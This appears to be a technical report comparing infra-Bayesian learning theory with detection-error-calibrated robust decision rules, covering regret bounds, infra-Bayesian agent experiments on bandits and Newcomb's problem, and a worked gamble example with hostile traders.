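A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction was suspicious of choosing policies by their worst case. They argued that in the worst case they might have a stroke within seconds, but nobody plans the day around that. They added that an agent does not know the true worst case if its hypotheses leave out some possibilities.

The reply was that infra-Bayesianism applies the maxmin rule within each hypothesis, not across all of them. One hypothesis can cap the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds, and the agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. On this account, the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

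This describes the agent well in the long run, but not at the start. An agent that gives hypotheses A and B equal weights and has one bet left will refuse it, even though the odd bits may be easy to predict. It is pessimistic about something it has merely not learned yet. If thousands of bits remain, the agent has a reason to find out whether the odd bits are predictable, and its pessimism fades if B turns out to be true. In the limit, it earns at least the value of the best true hypothesis in a learnable class, and the worst case covers only what that hypothesis leaves unspecified.

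Even then, "unknowable" means unknowable to this particular agent. If A were its only hypothesis, the agent could refuse to bet for ever, even if nine out of ten odd bits had been 1 for as long as it had watched, a pattern that a person would have noticed. The original objection that the agent is too cautious therefore still applies whenever the class lacks a hypothesis that the data would support. As for the reader's second point, the guarantee does depend on having a true hypothesis. A hypothesis that claims nothing is always true, but it may guarantee very little.

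The main limit is that some mistakes are irreversible. If one first move leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, and two hypotheses disagree about which is which, no policy has low regret under both. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do in this case.

### How fast the agent can learn

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves an explicit rate for an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions whose credal sets it does not know. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The expected number of trips on one road is an unknown constant, and so is the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. How that total splits between the beach and the cinema varies unpredictably with the weather, the films on show and the lights themselves. The agent learns the two constants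 but continues to prepare for the worst split.

Her algorithm combines optimism with pessimism. It picks the hypothesis with the highest value among those that the data have not ruled out, and takes the action that is best in the worst case under that hypothesis. It repeats this action until the outcomes rule out more hypotheses, then picks again. The agent earns the hypothesis's value if the hypothesis is true, and otherwise disappointing results will help rule it out.

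The proof needs four assumptions. Each credal set must depend only on the average outcome. A hypothesis must restrict that average by equations, not inequalities. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too abruptly with it. Finally, the unknown parameters must enter the equations linearly. Regret over $T$ rounds is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{R}{s}\,D^2K^{5/6}\sqrt{T},$$

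apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with a power of $T$. Here $D$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $K$ is the number of equations, $R$ measures the size of the parameters, and $s$ is small when the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the space of outcomes at a narrow angle. Average regret per round falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it by 90 per cent.

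Learning is much faster if the hypotheses are clearly separated, with total regret growing only with the logarithm of $T$. Separation here means that whenever a more optimistic hypothesis recommends an action that is suboptimal under the true one, their predictions about that action differ clearly.

The ban on inequalities is restrictive because many natural partial claims are inequalities, such as "at least 60 per cent of odd bits are 1". Kosoy constructs a family of problems in $n$ dimensions whose hypotheses get closer and closer to being inequalities. In the limit, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T^{(n-3)/(n-1)}$. With 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce average regret by at most 37 per cent. The betting example avoids the problem because the agent has only two actions to compare.

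Appel and Kosoy ask more generally which classes can be learned at a useful rate. Their answer depends on the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much an agent can lose against hypotheses that its observations barely distinguish from its current predictions. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of the remaining difference in predictions, and the agent can predict accurately enough, then regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

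The predictions come from an artificial betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who gains wealth when the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another bettor gains when the market overestimates the agent's reward. The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays constant, and since no bettor can win more than that total, large errors cannot continue. With a failure probability of 1 per cent, the bound on total prediction error, in the paper's units, is 12.2 for a thousand hypotheses and 19.1 for a million. Considering many more hypotheses therefore adds little to the bound, although it may make the computation much harder.

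For Kosoy's linear problems, the new method replaces the factor $D^2$ by $D$. Appel and Kosoy also apply it to problems in which each action changes the state of the world and the next state comes from a credal set. If an episode has $L$ steps and there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret over $T$ episodes is of the order of

$$L\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

With rewards on the same scale, the best earlier bound was of order $L(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If the constants and logarithms are similar, the new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 50 million episodes for a problem with ten states and five actions. Every episode also starts afresh, so a mistake cannot do harm beyond its own episode. Appel and Kosoy do not offer a computationally efficient algorithm, so these results show only how much data an agent needs in principle.

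### Good luck that no hypothesis explains

Low regret can force an agent to behave sensibly in an environment that none of its hypotheses fully describes. The *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* essay considers a sequence with a 1 at every position that is not divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, and a 0 everywhere else. The agent loses 2 points for each 1 and 1 point for each bad action. None of its hypotheses describes the whole sequence, but one of them specifies that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0, which fixes only a third of the bits.

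Under the hypothesis, an agent that always took the good action would lose at most 1.33 points a round, which is what it would lose if all the other bits were 1. In the actual sequence, about 61 per cent of the bits are 1. An agent that always took the bad action would lose 2.22 points a round, far more than the guaranteed maximum. A policy with low regret therefore cannot include a rule of taking the bad action whenever this sequence appears.

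A poorer set of hypotheses gives no such protection. Suppose the agent considers only hypotheses that limit the chance of a 1 in each round, and the bits alternate. The only hypotheses that could survive are those that let this chance be as high as 100%, and the best they guarantee is a loss of 2 points a round. The agent loses 1 point a round on average from the alternating bits and another from the bad action. It can keep taking the bad action forever without regret, because its good luck with the bits offsets the extra loss.

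The essay calls this the problem of the hot stove. An agent may have learned that the stove burns, but if enough good things happen that its hypotheses do not explain, the guarantee no longer stops it from touching the stove. A commenter replied that an agent touches the stove to explore, and that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. This is a reasonable defence of particular algorithms, but it concedes that low regret alone does not rule out the behaviour.

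One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything the agent does not model. But it is hard to choose the period over which to average. Longer and longer runs of good and bad luck can refute a limit averaged over any fixed period, and an agent cannot test a limit averaged over its whole lifetime until most of that lifetime is over.

### Experiments with a working agent

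In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian agent for small problems in which the state does not change. They first confirmed that it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent when given a single, fully specified probability model.

Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on two slot machines, each of which pays either 1 point or nothing. Before every round, an unknown mechanism resets each machine's chance of paying, to between 30 and 70 per cent for the first and between 40 and 80 per cent for the second. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points a round. At worst, this is 0.3 points a round less than the first machine would have paid on average. An agent that always played the first could fall short by 0.5.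 The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent because the agents it is compared with start out certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine.

The agent would never switch, even if the first machine kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary might be setting a trap. But an agent can have low regret without refusing to switch. The simple algorithm that plays whichever machine has paid best so far would also secure an average of about 0.4 in the long run, and would take advantage of the first machine for as long as it paid more.

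Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, taking only the closed box when accuracy was above 55 per cent. It knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test involved neither learning nor pessimism.

The most informative experiment has two machines that give 1 point with chances of 70 and 30 per cent, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each play of the 70 per cent machine also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The published losses imply that this chance is 1 per cent and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which machine gives points more often, but no prior over whether the world is risky. The Bayesian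 agents in the table choose the action with the highest expected reward, and their prior is the probability they give to a risky world. Regret is the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
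| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, it plays the worse machine in about 99 rounds out of 100, and its median regret is 99 times that of the Bayesian. The risky worlds are too rare to make up for this, because even if the Bayesian lost 960 points in each of them, that would add only 9.6 points to its average regret.

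The Bayesian's failure also depends on a very confident prior. The better-paying machine's ordinary advantage is only 0.4 points per play, but the machine is worth 10 points less per play in a risky world than in a safe one. A Bayesian that puts the chance of a risky world above about 4 per cent will therefore avoid that machine once it has identified it. A Bayesian with no information about the risk could start from 50 per cent and be just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

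Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds remain linear, so the bounds do not guarantee that the loss per round falls to zero. In the safe worlds the loss stays at 0.4 points per round, because the agent avoids the only machine that could show whether the world is safe. Even 100 plays of that machine without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the world is safe, since 37 per cent of such runs in a risky world would also produce none.

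The agent is cautious because Aryal and colleagues placed the safe and risky worlds in one set and applied the maxmin rule to it. If they had treated the two worlds as separate hypotheses with prior weights, each hypothesis would have been an ordinary probability model, and the agent would have been Bayesian. A prior over hypotheses therefore limits pessimism only about the possibilities the modeller chooses to separate into different hypotheses.

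## The two limits on pessimism applied to one decision problem

Detection-error calibration limits pessimism according to the length of a data record, while infra-Bayesianism limits it according to what an agent can learn. No published work seems to compare the two directly, so the comparison, the gamble and its figures are original to this report.

### A gamble with a small expected gain

In every period an agent can take a gamble or decline it and receive nothing. Under the reference model, the gamble's payoffs are independent and normal, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent has a record of 200 past payoffs and applies the maxmin rule to a set calibrated at an error rate of 10 per cent. The set allows the mean to shift by up to 0.181, so the worst-case mean is −0.131 and the agent declines.

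If the reference mean is estimated from those 200 payoffs, it is only 0.7 standard errors above zero. A Bayesian with no initial opinion would put the chance of a positive mean at 76 per cent and accept. The calibrated agent would accept only if the modeller chose an error rate above 36 per cent, which is far outside the range economists use.

Suppose that the agent sees the payoff in every period, whether or not it takes the gamble, and resizes the set as the record grows. If its estimate stays at 0.05, it accepts the gamble after about 2,630 observations, or after about 1,130 at an error rate of 20 per cent. In the penalty form of the problem, only half the shift counts against the gamble, so the two figures fall to about 660 and 280. Collecting 2,630 observations takes just over seven years if the gamble is available once a day, and more than six centuries if it is available once a quarter.

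### When only those who play see the payoffs

Now suppose the agent sees a payoff only when it takes the gamble. The calibrated agent declines, so its record stays at 200 observations, the permitted shift stays at 0.181, and it declines in every later period. It would do so even if the true mean were 0.5. If the true mean is 0.05, it forgoes an expected payoff of 500 by declining for 10,000 periods.

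An infra-Bayesian agent can consider, for every number $h$, the hypothesis that the gamble's expected payoff is at least $h$ each time the agent takes it. If this hypothesis is true for some positive $h$, an agent that never tries the gamble has a regret of at least $hN$ over the next $N$ periods, so its average regret per period stays at or above $h$. To keep its regret low under all these hypotheses, the agent has to try the gamble.

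A simple rule is enough. The agent takes the gamble in every period until it has lost a total of $B$, then declines for good. If the mean is always at least $h$, the chance that the losses ever reach $B$ is at most $e^{-2hB}$. Each period after a mistaken stop adds $h$ to the regret, so regret against this hypothesis is at most

$$hN e^{-2hB}.$$

This bound is largest when $h=1/(2B)$, where it equals $N/(2eB)$. If the gamble is bad, the agent's regret is about $B$, because it could have avoided the whole loss by declining. The two regrets are equal when

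$$B=\sqrt{\frac{N}{2e}}\approx 0.43\sqrt N .$$

| Periods to come | Loss at which the agent stops | Average number of trials if the mean is −0.131 | Expected gain if the mean is 0.05, at least | Gain with no mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1 | 50 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 13.6 | 110 | 37 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 330 | 493 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 136 | 1,040 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The last loss usually takes the total slightly past the limit, by a little over half a unit on average when the mean is near zero. The rule would be much more dangerous if one trial could be ruinous. Appel and Kosoy rule this out by assuming every reward lies between 0 and 1.

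With 10,000 periods to come, the agent risks about 43 for a gain of at least 493. With 200 periods to come, it risks 6.1 for a gain that could be as low as 4.5. Suppose the agent has a prior that puts some weight on the hypothesis that the mean is at least 0.05 and the rest on the hypothesis that the mean is at least −0.131. With 10,000 periods to come, the trial is worthwhile if the first hypothesis has a weight above about 8 per cent. In the last period, the agent takes the gamble only if that weight is above 72 per cent.

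The calibrated agent never tries the gamble because its plan ignores what it could learn. Some agents that use Hansen and Sargent's penalty do take learning into account. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) applies the penalty to an agent that chooses between one option with known returns and another with ambiguous returns. The agent explores the ambiguous option when its belief in that option is above a threshold, which rises with the agent's aversion to ambiguity. Such an agent might well try the gamble, but it would need a stronger belief in it than a Bayesian would.

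Li (2019) finds a similar effect under the maxmin rule in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*. The incentive to experiment with an option falls as that option becomes more ambiguous and rises as the other options become more ambiguous. Only one option in the gamble is ambiguous, so ambiguity can only discourage the trial.

Cogley, Colacito and colleagues (2008), in *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, study a central bank that is unsure whether it can exploit a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Bayes' law gives the bank a reason to experiment, but the bank also fears that both of its models of the trade-off are wrong and that the probabilities it assigns to them are wrong. Cogley and colleagues find that these two fears affect policy differently, so the bank's total doubt does not determine how much it experiments.

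In all three papers, the decision maker has something to learn about, which the calibrated set alone does not provide. Anderson and colleagues left learning out because, they argued, useful evidence would arrive too late to matter, but that reason does not apply to a daily gamble whose trial takes 330 days.

### When part of the payoff follows no stable pattern

Appel and Kosoy give the example of an AI system that manages a portfolio while other traders study its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense. Suppose the gamble is a trade of this kind. Its payoff has a stable part with a mean of 0.05, but other traders can raise or lower the mean payoff by up to 0.10 in any period. The agent sees the full record of 10,000 periods, over which the traders' influence happened to average zero.

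The reference model treats the payoffs as independent draws with a mean of 0.05. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the permitted shift is now 0.026, so the worst-case mean is 0.024 and the calibrated agent accepts. A longer record makes the agent more confident in this model, and with a million observations the worst-case mean would be 0.047. But the model is wrong about the traders, who could lower the mean to −0.05 tomorrow.

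If the traders lower the mean to −0.05 and keep it there, an agent that never revises its reference model loses 0.05 every period. An agent that re-estimates the mean and re-sizes the set every period stops after about 3,900 periods, having lost a little under 200.

The formula for the permitted shift uses the number of observations but not their values. Suppose a modeller takes the reference mean of 0.05 from theory and the true mean has been −0.02 all along. After 10,000 observations, the sample average would typically be about seven standard errors below the reference mean. The calibrated set would still run from 0.024 to 0.076, and the agent would still accept. Estimating the mean from the record avoids this error but does not help with features that the model leaves out, such as the traders.

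An infra-Bayesian agent can represent the traders with a credal set that allows every mean between −0.05 and 0.15, however long the record is. If that is its only hypothesis, it always declines the gamble. If it also considers the hypotheses that the mean is at least $h$, it has a reason to take the gamble while the gamble pays. As Appel and Kosoy point out, low regret against every hypothesis makes an agent take advantage of a favourable environment.

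Low regret limits the agent's total loss from the start, but the agent can still lose its past winnings. Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent has 100,000 periods ahead and follows the stopping rule with a limit of 136. It gains 500 in the first 10,000 periods, and then the traders turn against it. It keeps playing for about 12,700 more periods, until it has lost the 500 and another 136. The calibrated agent that re-estimates the mean does better here. The infra-Bayesian agent could instead divide the future into ten blocks of 10,000 periods and restart the rule in each, which would limit its loss in any later block to about 43. But it would then lose about 430, instead of 136, on a gamble that was bad throughout.

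What the agent can learn also depends on what it observes. Kosoy notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that her framework needs observations beyond the reward. An agent that sees the traders' influence separately can estimate the stable part of the payoff and be pessimistic only about the rest. If it sees only the total, it can't tell which part caused a low payoff, so it can learn only how well the gamble has done overall.

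### What each method needs and guarantees

| | Detection-calibrated set | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| What limits pessimism | The error rate of a test on $T$ observations | The true hypotheses that the agent can learn |
| Where data enter | Through their number, and through the reference model if the modeller estimates it | Through each observation, which may count against some hypotheses |
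| What the method guarantees | The highest worst-case payoff over the set | A long-run average payoff at least close to the best value that a true hypothesis guarantees |
| Main assumption | The true model is in the set | A useful hypothesis is true, the class is learnable, and no mistake is irreversible |
| What the user supplies | Reference model, $T$ and $p$ | Hypothesis class and, for an agent that plans with one, a prior |
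| What people can compute today | A formula for normal shocks with a constant shift, and simulation for many larger models | Small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state |

The calibrated set has a clear practical advantage, because a central bank can already simulate its model and obtain an error rate. Aryal and colleagues make their infra-Bayesian agent manageable by storing only the extreme points of each set. Their update creates no new extreme points, so the list does not grow as data arrive. They also reduce each slot machine's history to the numbers of plays and rewards. But their program cannot yet handle continuous states or large hypothesis classes, and even the gamble's normally distributed payoffs would first have to be rounded to a finite list of values.

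Appel and Kosoy's general prediction method is computable, though not necessarily fast, when there are finitely many outcomes and hypotheses. A problem with two slot machines is much simpler than a model of an economy.

The user also has to supply a lot of knowledge. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor chooses monthly doses for a patient with three symptoms. Earlier studies have established how treatment affects two of them, apart from a few unknown numbers for each patient. The third is hard to predict and may depend on the patient's history in a complicated way, so the agent prepares for the worst about it. The agent learns the unknown numbers, but the user has to decide which symptoms are predictable and write down the equations. That decision may be easier to defend than an error rate because medical evidence supports it, but it could still be wrong.

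A supporter of calibration could therefore object that the hypothesis class is as arbitrary as $p$. In the gamble, suppose the agent has learned that the stable part has a mean of 0.05. If its only hypothesis is that the traders can lower the mean by up to 0.04, it accepts for ever, and if the limit is 0.06 instead, it declines for ever. The modeller may have chosen between 0.04 and 0.06 for no good reason. Including both hypotheses helps, because the agent can act on the more favourable one until the data count against it. The modeller then has to choose prior weights instead of a single range, but these weights matter less as the horizon grows. The choice of $p$ also matters less as data accumulate, but an agent that declines the gamble and sees payoffs only when it plays never accumulates any.

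Regret bounds also promise little over short horizons. Kosoy quotes a standard bound for ordinary problems with independent payoffs. For $A$ actions and $N$ periods, a well-known optimistic algorithm has a regret of at most

$$8\sqrt{AN\ln N}+3A .$$

With two actions and 10,000 periods, the bound on regret is about 3,440. An agent that never took a gamble with a mean of 0.05 would have a regret of 500. The bound stays above the regret of never playing until $N$ reaches about 690,000. A sharper bound that uses the difference of 0.05 between the two actions falls below it after about 153,000 periods. The stopping rule does much better because it fits this one problem, and the algorithm itself may do far better than its bound. But neither bound is useful to someone who has 200 periods left and wants a general guarantee.

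Infra-Bayesians can make an equally serious objection to the calibrated set. Appel and Kosoy criticise most work on learning in robust decision problems for assuming that each ambiguity set is a ball around a central model and that the training data come from that model. They want an agent that learns from the real environment, which may have no such central model. Detection-error calibration also centres its set on a reference model and simulates half of its data from that model, even if the real environment is quite different.

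### A detection test inside a learning agent

The two methods use closely related measures of evidence, which makes it natural to combine them. Appel and Kosoy measure errors in prediction by the squared Hellinger distance. For two normal distributions with the same variance whose means differ by $w$ standard deviations, this distance is

$$1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{w^2}{8}\Big),$$

and $w^2/8$ is exactly the Chernoff rate that limits the detection-error probability.

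Their algorithm already contains something like a detection test. In each period it predicts the outcome of every action, compares the predictions with each hypothesis, and adds up the errors. It then drops every hypothesis whose total error is too large. The user chooses the probability of dropping a true hypothesis, which plays a role similar to that of $p$.

Suppose that the gamble's mean is −0.131 and the agent predicts its payoffs perfectly. The hypothesis that the mean is at least 0.05 then accumulates an error of 0.0041 per trial. With 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the agent would need about 3,000 trials to drop it. If it kept playing until then, it would lose about 390, compared with the 43 it risks over 10,000 periods under the stopping rule. The loss is larger because the general test also has to work for 999 other hypotheses.

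Economists have also built combinations by starting with a robust decision maker and letting it learn. In *Ambiguous State Dynamics, Learning, and Endogenous Long-Run Risk* (Choi, 2019), an agent tries to infer a hidden state and is unsure how that state drifts over time. The agent forms a set of possible drifts by keeping those that a statistical test does not reject, updates this set as data arrive, and applies the maxmin rule. The data therefore affect which models the agent fears, as in Epstein and Schneider's learning rule.

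Heyen (2014) shows that Epstein and Schneider's rule for rejecting models during learning can make a decision maker prefer a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of balls to the same bet on an urn with known odds. The maxmin rule was meant to explain the opposite preference. Heyen proposes two modifications, each of which removes the anomaly. Other maxmin agents that use a detection test may have the same problem and are worth checking for it.

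Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, comes closest to combining the strengths of both methods. The agent starts with a set $Q$ of structured models and updates a prior μ over them by Bayes' law. It also fears that all of them are wrong, and values an action $a$ at

$$\int_Q \min_{p}\big\{E_p[u(a)]+\theta R(p,q_a)\big\}\,d\mu(q),$$

where $u(a)$ is the utility that the action yields, $q_a$ is the distribution of outcomes that model $q$ predicts for it, and $R$ is relative entropy. Hansen and Sargent keep θ fixed. Lanzani's agent lowers it when the structured models explain the past badly, so its caution increases, and raises it when they explain the past well.

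This helps the agent whose reference mean is 0.05 when the true mean is −0.02. The true model is one of the alternatives in the minimum, so the actual expected payoff can fall short of the agent's valuation by at most θ times the relative entropy of the true model. That entropy is 0.00245. Suppose the agent estimates it from past payoffs and sets θ so that the product is 0.01. Then θ is about 4.1, the gamble's value is about −0.07, and the agent declines. If the reference model were correct, the estimated entropy would tend to zero, θ would grow without limit, and the agent would eventually accept. The user must still choose the tolerance of 0.01, but it is easier to interpret than θ because it is in the same units as the payoff.

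Lanzani wants the agent to secure the maxmin payoff even if all its models are wrong, and to do as well as a Bayesian in the long run if one of them is right. Adjusting caution by a likelihood ratio achieves both goals, while Hansen and Sargent's original rule does not. For example, a fixed θ low enough to protect the agent from a wrong model also makes it refuse a good gamble forever.

This agent may try a gamble it has been declining. Declining always pays zero, as every model predicts, so a long period of declining improves the models' overall record and reduces the agent's caution. Lanzani describes a similar cycle in monetary policy. A central bank follows a conservative policy whose effects its models explain well, becomes less worried about its models, and adopts a more aggressive policy. When the models fail to explain the results, it returns to the conservative one. The agent offered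 the gamble would play because its doubts had faded, not because it wanted information. If its models gave the gamble a negative mean, it would never play, and so would never discover if they were wrong.

Lanzani also assumes that each action has a fixed distribution of outcomes, which excludes the hostile traders. A modeller could handle them by dividing the pessimism in two. The agent would apply the detection limit to the stable part of the payoff, which it can learn, and keep the full range of 0.10 for the traders. It would accept after about 2,630 observations if the estimated mean of the stable part were 0.15, but would always decline if that mean were 0.05.

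The calibrated sets could also serve as hypotheses for an infra-Bayesian agent. One hypothesis would be that the gamble's mean is within 0.181 of the reference mean, and others would put it within 0.10, 0.04 or 0.02. Under the widest set, the agent can guarantee itself nothing better than declining, but under the narrowest it can guarantee 0.03 a period by gambling. An agent with low regret against all of them has to try the gamble, and the error rates would affect only the prior weights. Nobody seems to have worked out this combination for problems larger than the gamble, where the number of possible sets grows quickly. The combination also would not settle how much the traders could lower the mean, because a record in which they never used their full influence does not show the extent of that influence.
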